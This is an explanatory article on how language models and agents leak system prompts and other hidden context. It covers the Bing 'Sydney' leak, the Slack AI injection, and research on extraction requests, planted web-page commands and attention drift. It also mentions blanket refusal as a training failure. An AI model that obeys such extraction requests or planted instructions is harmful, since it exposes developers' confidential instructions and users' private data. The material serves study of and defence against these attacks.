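# How language models and agents disclose system prompts and stored memory in answer to ordinary queries

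## What a model reads before it answers, and who is meant to see it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Most companies that sell a chatbot or an assistant rent a model instead of training their own. They steer it with written instructions, called the system prompt, which their software places before the customer's text. Customers normally don't see these instructions, but the model can only follow them if they are in its input, and text in its input can appear in its reply. Prompt extraction, also called prompt leaking, means recovering some or all of a hidden system prompt by sending the model messages and reading its replies.

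A model's input usually contains hidden text besides the system prompt. Many products are now agents, meaning language models that take actions through tools over several steps. An agent's input may include descriptions of those tools, company documents and notes from earlier conversations.

### One request to a customer-service agent

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken. Before the model answers, the shop's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces one answer.

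A model usually reads the system prompt first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes a sample prompt for the fictional Acme Corp. In it, the developer (the firm building a product on OpenAI's model) tells the assistant not to grant discounts or refunds, which in-store staff must approve, and to use empathetic wording when it explains this to customers who complain. The developer lets the assistant tell customers about the rule on discounts and refunds but forbids it to mention the instruction about wording.

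The model may also have tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that books a call with a member of staff. Developers declare each tool as structured data, with a name, a plain-language purpose and a list of the inputs it takes, but the model receives the declaration as text. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the company's software injects the definitions into the system message, where they take up room in the context and are billed like any other input. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar process for the Claude models, in which the software combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer wrote into a single system prompt.

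The shop may have thousands of pages of policies and manuals, far too many to include, so its software retrieves a few passages. It converts each passage and the customer's message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that similar texts lie close together. In top-k retrieval, the software then puts only the k passages that score as most similar to the message into the context. With k set to 3, a complaint about a kettle might bring in the returns policy, the warranty terms and a page on small appliances.

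An agent's short-term memory is the conversation so far, which the software supplies again at every turn because the model keeps nothing between requests. Its long-term memory consists of records that it keeps between sessions and retrieves when they seem relevant, often by the same similarity score. A note that this customer returned a toaster in March could enter the context as a line of text.

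The customer's message typically comes near the end. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), a guide to the company's openly downloadable gpt-oss models, shows how the full input is laid out. Each message has a short header naming its role, followed by its content, with special markers at the boundaries. Software joins the messages and converts them into tokens, the units a model processes, each about a word or part of a word. The sequence ends with a header that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. In the guide's example, the user asks about the weather and the model continues with a call to a weather tool. The application then halts the model, runs the tool, appends the result as another message and feeds the whole sequence back in. An agent that makes six calls one after another therefore receives its system prompt seven times before the customer gets an answer.

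The roles in that format are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. They mark where a message came from and which instruction should take priority in a conflict, with system at the top and tool output at the bottom. OpenAI reserves the system role for its own messages, and the developer message carries what nearly everyone else calls the system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes the labels as conventions rather than a separation built into the architecture, so a model has to learn in training what they imply, and that learning can fail. Some earlier models had no labels. For GPT-3, an application joined the developer's instructions and the user's text and submitted them as a single string.

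### Which parts are private

Users typically see their own messages, the assistant's replies and sometimes tool calls and their results. The rest is privileged context, which they are not meant to read. OpenAI compares the model to a new help desk employee who uses the company's training manual to answer customers' questions but does not hand it over to them.

OpenAI treats some facts in the hidden messages as generally fine to share, including the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff and the tools available to it. By default, the assistant should keep the verbatim text private, along with any paraphrase or outline from which someone could reconstruct it. It should not confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. This is a demanding standard because the assistant acts on those instructions in plain view of the customer. Where a developer has built its own application on OpenAI's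 models, the *Model Spec* says, the assistant cannot tell whether there is any end user distinct from the developer. The same question may come from a developer debugging the prompt or a stranger trying to copy it.

Security organisations advise developers not to rely on any of this. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, gave system prompt leakage its own entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications and warned that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret". OWASP broadened the entry in its 2026 list and renamed it hidden context exposure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The entry now also covers tool descriptions and policy text, and OWASP tells developers to assume that people can discover all of it.

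### Prompt injection and its relatives

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an instruction its operator did not intend. Software developer Simon Willison named it in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the site runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison wanted a language model with the same two inputs but admitted that he had no idea how feasible it was.

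An injection is direct when the user sends it and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) examined the indirect route. Prompt extraction is mostly direct, because the person who wants the text is the user. Indirect injection can also be used to steal data. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which someone planted a message in a public Slack channel, and Slack's AI assistant then leaked data from a victim's private channels through a malicious link.

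*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) divides injections by their aim into goal hijacking and prompt leaking. With the shop's agent, goal hijacking would mean getting it to drop customer service and print a slogan the attacker chose, while prompt leaking would mean getting it to print Acme's rule about empathetic wording. Prompt leaking can happen without visible goal hijacking, since a model may disclose a secret while carrying out a harmless-looking task.

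A jailbreaker wants content that the model's maker has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for violence, and may have no interest in what Acme wrote. Authors disagree about how jailbreaking relates to injection. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes a jailbreak, which makes a malicious request look benign, from an injection, which makes user input look like a system-level instruction. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a subset of injection. Their usage is easier to apply to prompt extraction, because a successful request need not look like a system instruction. On either usage, a model's resistance to harmful requests is poor evidence of whether it will keep a prompt private.

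People also confuse prompt extraction with the extraction of training data. Models memorise some passages from their training text, and the right query can make a model recite one. These passages are stored in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so every product built on the same model shares the risk of disclosing them. The system prompt is part of the context of a single request. Acme can rewrite it at any time, and the model can no longer disclose the old version once the software stops sending it.

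### The first disclosures, 2022 and 2023

Perez and Ribeiro published the first figures in November 2022. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, ran them on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model, and attacked them with short handwritten messages. Goal hijacking worked in up to 58.6% of attempts and prompt leaking in up to 23.6%. Leaking depended heavily on phrasing. A bare demand to print the instructions succeeded 2.9% of the time, while presenting the request as a proofreading job worked best. These models are no longer in use and the rates are out of date, but the sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust any claim that a prompt is safe if only one phrasing was tested.

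The subject became public three months later through Microsoft's Bing Chat search assistant, unveiled on 7 February 2023. The next day, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, used a prompt injection to obtain the list of statements that governed the assistant, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The list gave the assistant the internal alias Sydney, told it not to disclose that alias, and told it to decline requests for its rules because "they are confidential and permanent" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

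At first, nobody outside Microsoft could be sure that the text was real. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the model might have made it up. Liu's best evidence was that the assistant kept reciting similar text. On 14 February, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the prompt was genuine. The company described the rules as part of "an evolving list of controls", BGR reported. By then, Microsoft had apparently blocked the method Liu used. *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (Jones, 2023) reported that Liu thought the change was probably small and suspected that ways around it remained.

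### A threat model for prompt extraction

Vendors rarely confirm that an extracted prompt is real. A claim to have found the prompt of GitHub's Copilot Chat also circulated in 2023, and Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, noted that such efforts usually lack the real hidden text to check against. They therefore measured extraction on prompts they already had. Their threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do, is a convenient reference point for most later work.

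A service holds a secret prompt p. When a user sends a query q, the service passes both to a language model and returns the output:

f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

The attacker is anyone who can use the service. They send a series of attack queries a_1, …, a_k, collect the replies, and process them into a single guess g at the prompt:

g = reconstruct(f_p(a_1), …, f_p(a_k))

Here "reconstruct" means any manipulation of the replies as text, even just choosing the most promising one. Zhang and colleagues allow roughly 100 queries, because real services charge for use and limit its rate, and the service starts afresh after each query. The attacker has only black-box access, which means they can send messages and read replies but cannot see the model's weights, its architecture or the probabilities it assigned to each token. Zhang and colleagues have a commercial motive in mind, since anyone who has the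 prompt can more or less reproduce a product that consists of a rented model plus a prompt. Perez and Ribeiro add another motive, that an attacker can learn the application's rules from a leaked prompt, which helps in planning the next attack.

Zhang and colleagues score success in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of p to appear word for word somewhere in g. They check sentence by sentence because models like to open with a pleasantry or number the lines, and neither habit makes the leak any less complete. The approximate match forgives small differences in spacing or capital letters. It takes the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of p:

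|LCS(tokens(p), tokens(g))| / |tokens(p)| ≥ 90%

For a prompt of 200 tokens, a guess passes if it contains 180 of them in the right order. Both scores measure only how much of the prompt the guess contains, so adding invented text doesn't lower them.

Neither score counts a faithful paraphrase as a disclosure, though OpenAI's standard does. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's article in Chinese, reports a small experiment that shows how much this can matter. Eric planted a made-up policy, containing a code word and three facts, in four places: the system text, a block marked as developer instructions, a retrieved note and a tool description. In 20 runs where the user asked only for a summary of public material, the model, a version of Google's open Gemma 4, disclosed nothing. In another 20 runs, the user also asked for the hidden policy. Of those replies, 19 gave at least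 two of the three facts correctly, but only 10 reproduced the code word exactly. In the other nine, the model had inserted formatting backslashes into the code word, which would defeat an exact comparison but not confuse a human reader. Five runs per location are too few to rank the locations, and the experiment covered only one model. Still, the model disclosed the policy in four of the five runs that used the tool description and in all five for each of the other locations, so it seems reasonable to let p stand for the whole privileged context and not for the system prompt alone.

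Long-term memory fits the notation less well, because Zhang and colleagues treat the hidden text p as fixed while the attacker varies the query. An agent with top-k retrieval selects the records most similar to the query, so its hidden text changes with the query.

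## Why a model repeats text it was told to keep private

Developers often try to protect a system prompt by adding a sentence telling the model not to disclose it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,200 commercial applications and found such a sentence in about 52% of those that leaked. The sentence is ordinary text in the context, like the instructions it is supposed to protect and the message asking for them, and the model computes its reply from all three.

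Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models so often follow a request to reveal text over an instruction to keep it private. Most of these explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them varies considerably in quality, and much of it comes from attacks other than prompt extraction.

### Learning whose instructions count

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) blamed such disclosures on models' failure to rank instructions by priority. They compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. They proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which places system instructions above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs and documents.

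A model that follows the hierarchy still obeys users most of the time. If a customer asks Acme's support agent to reply in Spanish, the agent should comply because the request fits the developer's aims. It should ignore or refuse only requests that conflict with those aims, such as a demand to recite its rules.

For prompt extraction, Wallace and colleagues generated two kinds of training examples. They paired explicit requests for the system message with refusals, and ordinary questions, such as whether the assistant has a browser, with helpful answers. They produced some of the refusals by having a model act as if it could not see the system message. When asked about the first message in the chat, the model would falsely reply that the user's message was the first. This goes further than the neither-confirm-nor-deny rule in OpenAI's later *Model Spec*.

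The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and ordinary training data, and compared it with a copy trained on the ordinary data alone. Defence against prompt extraction improved by 63%, on a test that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained more than half the words of a system prompt. The model also protected passwords better, although it had seen no examples of password theft in training. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well. Since the two models differed only in the hierarchy examples, the improvement is good evidence that a lack of such training causes some leaks. That lack does not explain the leaks that remain, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to stay vulnerable to powerful attacks.

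Results in OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) hint that an instruction's label affects whether a model follows it. On attacks from Tensor Trust, an online prompt injection game, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.86 when the user's message conflicted with a system message but 0.76 when it conflicted with a developer message, where outside firms put their instructions. After further hierarchy training, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.91.

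Models may learn some of this without being deliberately taught. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that modern training data consist largely of conversations with role labels, in which the assistant almost always obeys the system message. However, published recipes train at most three or four levels of priority, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), and an agent's context can hold more kinds of text than that.

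### What role labels do inside the model

A word such as "print" normally enters a model as the same list of numbers, called an embedding, whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a customer's email. The model has to work out from the surrounding text whether to act on it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead marks each token as instruction or data from the first layer onward. It leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged. For tokens that are only data, it takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a).

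The researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary instruction data that contained no attacks. To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, they planted an unrelated instruction in one or the other. A model scored well if it carried out the planted instruction only when it appeared among the instructions. Scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of comparison models that used special tokens to mark the two parts. In another test, the researchers restored the planted instruction's ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then carried it out almost twice as often. Because this test changed the suspected cause directly, it is some of the best evidence available on prompt injection in general.

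The method helped less with prompt extraction. One of the benchmarks, Gandalf, comes from a game in which players try to get a password out of a system prompt. Averaged over the six models, the attacks succeeded about 56% of the time without the rotation and 47% with it, and on Llama 2 7B they succeeded more often with it. One likely reason is that a chatbot's customers are entitled to give it instructions. A shop wants its agent to act on a refund request, so the agent cannot treat everything the customer types as data rather than instructions. Learning not to obey data also does not teach a model to avoid quoting its instructions.

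Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models register the existing labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role a token belongs to. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels of five different roles, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on real conversations with the wrong labels. In four open models, the probes gave user-style text labelled as tool output a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. The researchers use the term role confusion for this pattern, in which the model represents text according to how it sounds and largely disregards its label.

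Researchers tested whether the apparent source of a text affects a model's behaviour by building an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. When they rewrote the imitation in a different style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, using a command planted in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

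These experiments show that style affects behaviour. The evidence that it does so by causing role confusion is a little weaker, because Ye and colleagues varied the text and not the activations, and a change of wording could also affect behaviour in some other way. Impersonation also does not explain why a model discloses its prompt in response to a plain request, which comes from a real user and sounds like one.

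Ye and colleagues also found that tokens registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the input, and inserting genuine system labels made no difference. Developers commonly put the rule against disclosure at the end of the system prompt. If the result holds for deployed products, a long prompt puts that rule where the model is least likely to treat it as a system instruction. This remains a prediction, because the study tested harmful requests and file theft rather than disclosure.

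### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In older work on jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (*Jailbroken*, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) names competing objectives as one reason safety training fails. Developers train a model to follow instructions and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, but they also train it to refuse harmful ones. An attacker can word a request so that these goals conflict. The proofreading requests that worked best for Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 are an example, since correcting a text is an everyday task and refusing would normally be a mistake. The conflict may be harder to resolve for system prompts than for dangerous content. Instructions for building a weapon look harmful wherever they appear, while a rule about empathetic wording is harmless text that is secret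 only because a developer wants it to be.

Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text and its refusals from a much smaller set, so it can carry out some requests that its safety training did not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as overfitting, in which refusals depend on patterns seen in training. A model might refuse a blunt request for its prompt in English and comply with an equivalent one in another language. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues obtained a secret from 300 models, 170 of them in an exchange that involved a language other than English. This is consistent with the explanation but does not test it, because the study was not designed to isolate causes. The password result of Wallace and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because the training carried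 over to a kind of request it had not covered.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failures a "prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for jailbreaks are still poorly understood. The same seems true of prompt extraction. Once a request has succeeded, it is easy to attribute it to one failure or the other, but predicting which requests will work is much harder.

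Safety training that competes with other objectives or fails to generalize cannot fully explain the leaks, because models without safety training leak prompts too. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, ran extraction attempts on Pythia, a family of models trained only to continue text, and recovered more as the models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Copying text from the context is a basic ability of language models, and larger ones seem to be better at it.

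### Attention and the copying of text

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different parts of its context. For every token, the model computes a key vector, used for matching, and a value vector, which holds what the token can contribute. For the position where it is about to produce the next token, it also computes a query vector q. (This is a different thing from the query a user sends.) Each earlier token i then receives a score, or logit:

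ℓ_i = q · k_i / √d_k

Here k_i is the token's key vector and d_k is the number of entries in it. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

a_i = e^(ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j)

The model multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

Liang and colleagues looked for traces of copying in the attention weights. In three exact extractions, some heads strongly linked each output token to the neighbouring position in the hidden prompt. In three failed attempts, such links were close to zero beyond the first two layers. Six cases are very few, and any model reciting a text will probably attend to it, regardless of what started the recitation.

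Liang and colleagues also suggested that models leak familiar text more readily. In two small models, prompts with lower perplexity, meaning wording the model could predict more easily, did leak more. But tool descriptions full of arbitrary web addresses and keys were more likely to leak in full than prose of similar length, a result they found counterintuitive.

### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues studied how models respond when a rule against disclosing the system prompt conflicts with a message asking for it. They combined 10 system prompts with 100 such rules and 200 extraction requests, which gave 200,000 cases for each of three small open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4.1 classified each reply by comparing it with the real prompt. An extraction counted as a success only if the model explicitly revealed the prompt, and as a failure only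 if it clearly refused.

For each case they calculated the defense attention ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the output tokens to each token of the rule, and A_adv is the same average for the attacker's message. Both normally come from the model's last layer. A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention per token, and a lower ratio means more attention to the attacker's message. In all three models, successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, and this difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

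Yang and colleagues call this attention drift, a shift of attention from the rule to the attacker's message during generation. A difference at the first token means that much of the outcome is decided before the model has produced a word, although the name suggests a gradual process.

Yang and colleagues then traced the imbalance through the calculation. The internal representations of the two groups of tokens were about equally strong, and their key vectors differed only slightly. A clear gap appeared when the model multiplied the keys by the query vector, and softmax then widened it. They attribute the initial gap to alignment, since the query vector reflects the reply the model is about to give, and the user's message, which asks for that reply, matches it better than a general rule does.

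In a small example that ignores the rest of the context, the attacker's message and the rule have four tokens each. The message's tokens score 2, 1, −3 and −3, and the rule's score 1, −3, −3 and −3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives the message a total of 7.39 + 2.72 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 10.21 and the rule 2.72 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 2.87. The message therefore gets 78% of the attention and the rule 22%, a DAR of 0.22. The five tokens that scored −3 get less than 2% in total. If the message's highest score were 3 instead of 2, its share would be 89%.

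In the real models, too, most scores were negative and counted for little. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the outcome from the scores at or above zero. If ρ is the share of a group's tokens with such scores and μ is the average of those scores, then the attention per token compares roughly as follows:

A_adv / A_def ≈ e^(μ_adv − μ_def) × ρ_adv / ρ_def

The table gives their measurements for successful attacks. The last column works out the approximation from them.

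| Model | ρ, message | ρ, rule | μ, message | μ, rule | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.54% | 1.39% | 0.335 | 0.242 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.58% | 3.31% | 0.727 | 0.631 | 1.19 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.71% | 5.84% | 0.616 | 0.523 | 1.64 |

These ratios correspond to a DAR of about 0.45, 0.46 and 0.38. All three tilt towards the attacker's message, but much less than in the single case that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration, where the model neglects the rule almost totally. Their account may still be right, because averages can hide a few tokens with very high scores, which softmax would magnify most, but the averages alone do not establish it.

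### Does attention drift cause leaks?

The main comparison is correlational. Yang and colleagues sorted the attacks by outcome and found that attention differed between the two groups, but the successful and failed requests were also worded differently. Causation could also run the other way. If something else in the model has already made a refusal likely, the first token of the refusal may attend to the rule because the rule is about refusing. An attention weight also measures only how much of a token's value vector enters the sum, so two tokens with equal weights can affect the reply very differently.

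Yang and colleagues call attention drift a root cause of leakage in their summary, but elsewhere they write that leakage "correlates with attention drift". Their intervention provides some evidence that drift causes leaks. They trained a few extra input vectors to pull attention back to the rule, which reduced leaks, and this defence worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they left out the attention part of the training. But they also trained the vectors to produce a refusal, and leaving out that part weakened the defence slightly more. Attention drift probably contributes to leaks in these three models, which date from 2023 and 2024, but whether it plays the same role in current commercial models is unknown.

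### Why a model cannot simply refuse

A model that refused every question touching on its system prompt would avoid many of these failures but would serve customers poorly. Acme's agent has to apply the refund rule to answer a customer who wants a refund, and a customer may reasonably ask whether it can look up an order. An honest answer to either question reveals part of the prompt.

Wallace and colleagues trained their model to answer such questions, but it still refused more of them than the comparison model did. Training can also encourage blanket refusal, because a model rewarded for following its rules can earn many of those rewards by declining to do anything. OpenAI designed its 2026 training tasks so that blanket refusal would not be rewarded. The model's score on a test of needless refusals built from those tasks rose from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00, but a general measure of how much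 people liked its answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Ye and colleagues see the same problem in any defence that relies on recognising suspicious requests. A model that learns to distrust everything resembling a known attack will also distrust legitimate messages that look similar.

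## Single requests for the prompt, and how a true extraction is told from an invention

Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it for its system prompt. If the reply looks like one, they have to work out whether it is real, because a language model can invent plausible instructions as easily as it can copy existing ones. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues (published 2023, revised 2024) tested both how to extract prompts and how to tell whether the results were real. Later studies reuse their requests and scores.

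### A hundred and five ways of asking

The researchers began with five short requests written by hand. Most asked the model to repeat what it had read, and some added a pretext. On a development set of 400 prompts, these five were enough to extract most of the prompts. GPT-4 then paraphrased the five requests into another 100. For each prompt they attacked, the researchers sent all 105 requests separately and kept the most promising reply. This cost less than a dollar per prompt on GPT-4, but thousands of prompts would still have been expensive, so they sent GPT-4 only the 15 requests that had worked best in development.

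The test prompts came from three collections. Five hundred were from Unnatural Instructions, a set of short tasks written by a language model, such as counting the anagrams in a list of words. Another 200 were opening messages from ShareGPT, a website where people post their ChatGPT conversations. The remaining 153 were from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, whose entries give the model a role, such as food critic. Of the three collections, this one most closely resembles the prompts that companies write.

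Zhang and colleagues tried to extract these prompts from 11 models. The table shows the percentage of prompts they recovered from six of the models, averaged over the three collections. An exact match reproduces every sentence of the prompt word for word, and an approximate match reproduces at least 90% of its tokens in order.

| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
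| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 69.0% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 44.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

Newer models have replaced all 11, so the rates in the table are mainly of historical interest. They also describe an easy case, because nothing in the test told the models to keep their prompts private. Role labels alone made little difference. The GPT and Llama-2-chat models, which received the system prompt and the user's message under separate labels, leaked about as much as the Vicuna models, which received both as a single string.

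More capable models tended to leak slightly more, but the pattern was weak. Across 11 models, the correlation between leakage and score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.28. This accounts for about 8% of the variation between models, and with so few models it could easily be chance. The Llama-2-chat models leaked more as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 leaked slightly less than GPT-3.5, but the comparison is unfair because GPT-4 was tested with 15 requests and GPT-3.5 with 105.

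Some extraction attempts failed for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In one, the prompt told GPT-4 to read a text and identify the speaker. GPT-4 responded to the extraction request by saying that it had received no text, apparently because it had treated the request as the input to its task. Such confusion may help explain why GPT-4 revealed 94% of the role prompts but only 76% of the short tasks from Unnatural Instructions.

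Neither longer prompts nor random variation in the replies offered much protection. The correlation between a prompt's length and the share of it that leaked was only −0.07. When the researchers had three models pick words partly at random, as many products do, instead of always taking the most likely word, the success rate of extraction never fell by more than 12 percentage points.

### How close a guess has to be

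A guess can be an approximate match without being an exact one. Suppose a system prompt is 40 tokens long and the guess contains 37 of them (92.5%) in the right order. The guess is an approximate match, which requires only 36. If it omits or replaces the other three tokens, at least one sentence no longer appears word for word, so the guess is not an exact match. If those three tokens form a short sentence that the guess puts in the wrong place, every sentence still appears word for word, and the guess is also an exact match.

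Exact match can be too strict. One guess replaced "provided with" with "given" and otherwise reproduced the prompt, so it scored 95% but was not an exact match. The approximate score, which allows such differences, counted 76.5% of the role prompts as extracted from Llama-2-chat-7B, while exact match counted only 14.4%.

Approximate match has the opposite weakness, because the missing tokens may be the ones that matter. One test prompt contained an instruction to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The guess left out "or equal to" and scored 90.9%, although it would give the wrong label for 0.5. In a longer prompt, the missing tenth could include Acme's entire refund rule.

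Later researchers have changed the definitions, sometimes drastically. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, count an exact match only if the reply consists of the prompt and nothing else. A reply that opens with a pleasantry and then recites the whole prompt scores zero under this definition. They list an earlier study's scores for Zhang and colleagues' requests, which were 0.000 on a Falcon model and 0.004 on a Llama model. The definition also favours Das and colleagues' own requests, which they worded to discourage any extra text.

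Their main results use a looser measure, which requires the embeddings of the reply and the prompt to have a similarity of at least 0.9. By that measure, their requests extracted between 29% and 80% of prompts from GPT-4.1, depending on the request and the collection of prompts. As in the older experiment, these prompts contained no added rule against disclosure.

Newer models often disclose the content of a prompt without its wording. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) tested 110 requests in the style of Zhang and colleagues on three OpenAI models, using 30 system prompts from each of two collections. With GPT-5-mini, an average request produced an approximate match to the prompt's wording for only 1% of the prompts in one collection and 3% in the other. When a language model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the prompt, the averages were 42% and 30%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the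 two measures nearly agreed, at about 30% each.

Some of those paraphrases may be harmless. If a prompt only tells an assistant to count anagrams, the assistant paraphrases the prompt by explaining what it does. The judge and the word count also make different mistakes. On another set of requests, the judge found slightly fewer leaks from GPT-4.1-mini than the approximate match did, 59% against 61%. The judge may have missed some near-copies or rejected copies whose few missing words changed the meaning.

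The 86% for GPT-4 and the 3% average measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much progress has been made. Zhang and colleagues kept the best reply for each prompt, whereas Jawad and Brunel averaged over every request. With 30 prompts and 110 requests there are 3,300 replies, and 3% of them is 99. Those 99 could all concern one badly protected prompt, or each of the 30 prompts could have leaked to three or four of the requests. In the second case, an attacker who tried all the requests and recognised the best reply would have extracted every prompt.

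### Recognising a real extraction

All these scores require the real prompt, which an attacker does not have. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for evidence in the replies. They reasoned that a model inventing a prompt could produce many different plausible ones, so if differently worded requests produce the same text, the model is probably copying the hidden prompt.

When two replies agree, the probability that they are copies of the prompt depends on how often inventions also agree. Suppose that two replies are equally likely to be both copies or both inventions, that two copies agree 90% of the time, and that two inventions agree 5% of the time. If the replies agree, the probability that they are copies is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. If the model has a stock description of itself, so that its inventions agree half the time, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or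 about 64%.

Zhang and colleagues did not have to guess such numbers, because they could train a second model on cases where they knew the truth. They took 16,000 extractions from their development set and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model that is good at classifying text. In each training example, DeBERTa read one candidate extraction followed by others of the same prompt in random order. It learned to predict what fraction of the real prompt's tokens the candidate contained. For a new candidate e_i, the confidence score is

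P(e_i) = average over π of f(e_i | π(the other extractions))

Here f is DeBERTa's prediction and π is a random ordering of the other extractions. The order in which an attacker collected the replies should not matter, so the researchers averaged the predictions over eight orderings. They used the candidate with the highest score as the final guess.

Zhang and colleagues treat the score as a probability, though it is actually a predicted overlap. They accepted a guess as genuine if its score was above 90%. The precision, meaning the share of accepted guesses that really were approximate matches, was above 90% on every collection for five models and about 80% for Alpaca-7B. The development set contained no role prompts, so the estimator also seems to work on a kind of prompt it had not seen in training.

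Real products are a harder test. Zhang and colleagues obtained apparent system prompts from ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat and Claude 3 Sonnet by requesting them in several languages, then translated the replies into English and compared them. The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT than for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. ChatGPT's replies in four languages all gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2022 and a current date of 1 November 2023. That date is 22 months after the cutoff, so the model could hardly have learned it in training, and the text almost certainly came from the context. Bard's replies agreed less closely. They listed similar abilities, but some were in the first person and others in the third, and they read like a product description that the model might have learned in training. This looser agreement suggests that the replies share a source, but doesn't establish that the source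 is a system prompt.

An Anthropic employee had published a version of Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt, so the model's replies could be checked against it. Replies in French, Spanish and Portuguese matched most of it, but all of them lacked the same three sentences, about contested opinions and stereotypes, and added the same sentence about being unable to open links. The public version dated from 4 March 2024 and the replies from 13 March, and Zhang and colleagues think that Anthropic probably changed the prompt in between, which would explain both differences. The shared addition is persuasive evidence that the extra sentence was in the prompt, since three separate inventions would be unlikely to coincide so closely. The shared omission is weaker evidence that the missing sentences were absent from the prompt, because a model that always skipped the same passage would leave the same gap in every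 language.

Others have adopted the idea without training an estimator. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of automated extraction, scores the agreement between repeated uses of one technique and between different techniques. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined six programming assistants, including Cursor and Claude Code, and pooled every sentence that any of their methods recovered from a product. Each method's score is its share of the pool. The scores allow a rough comparison between methods, but invented sentences count the same as real ones. If only one method recovers anything, it scores 1.00 regardless of accuracy. Xie and colleagues therefore also read the recovered text and reported no high score that rested on invented material.

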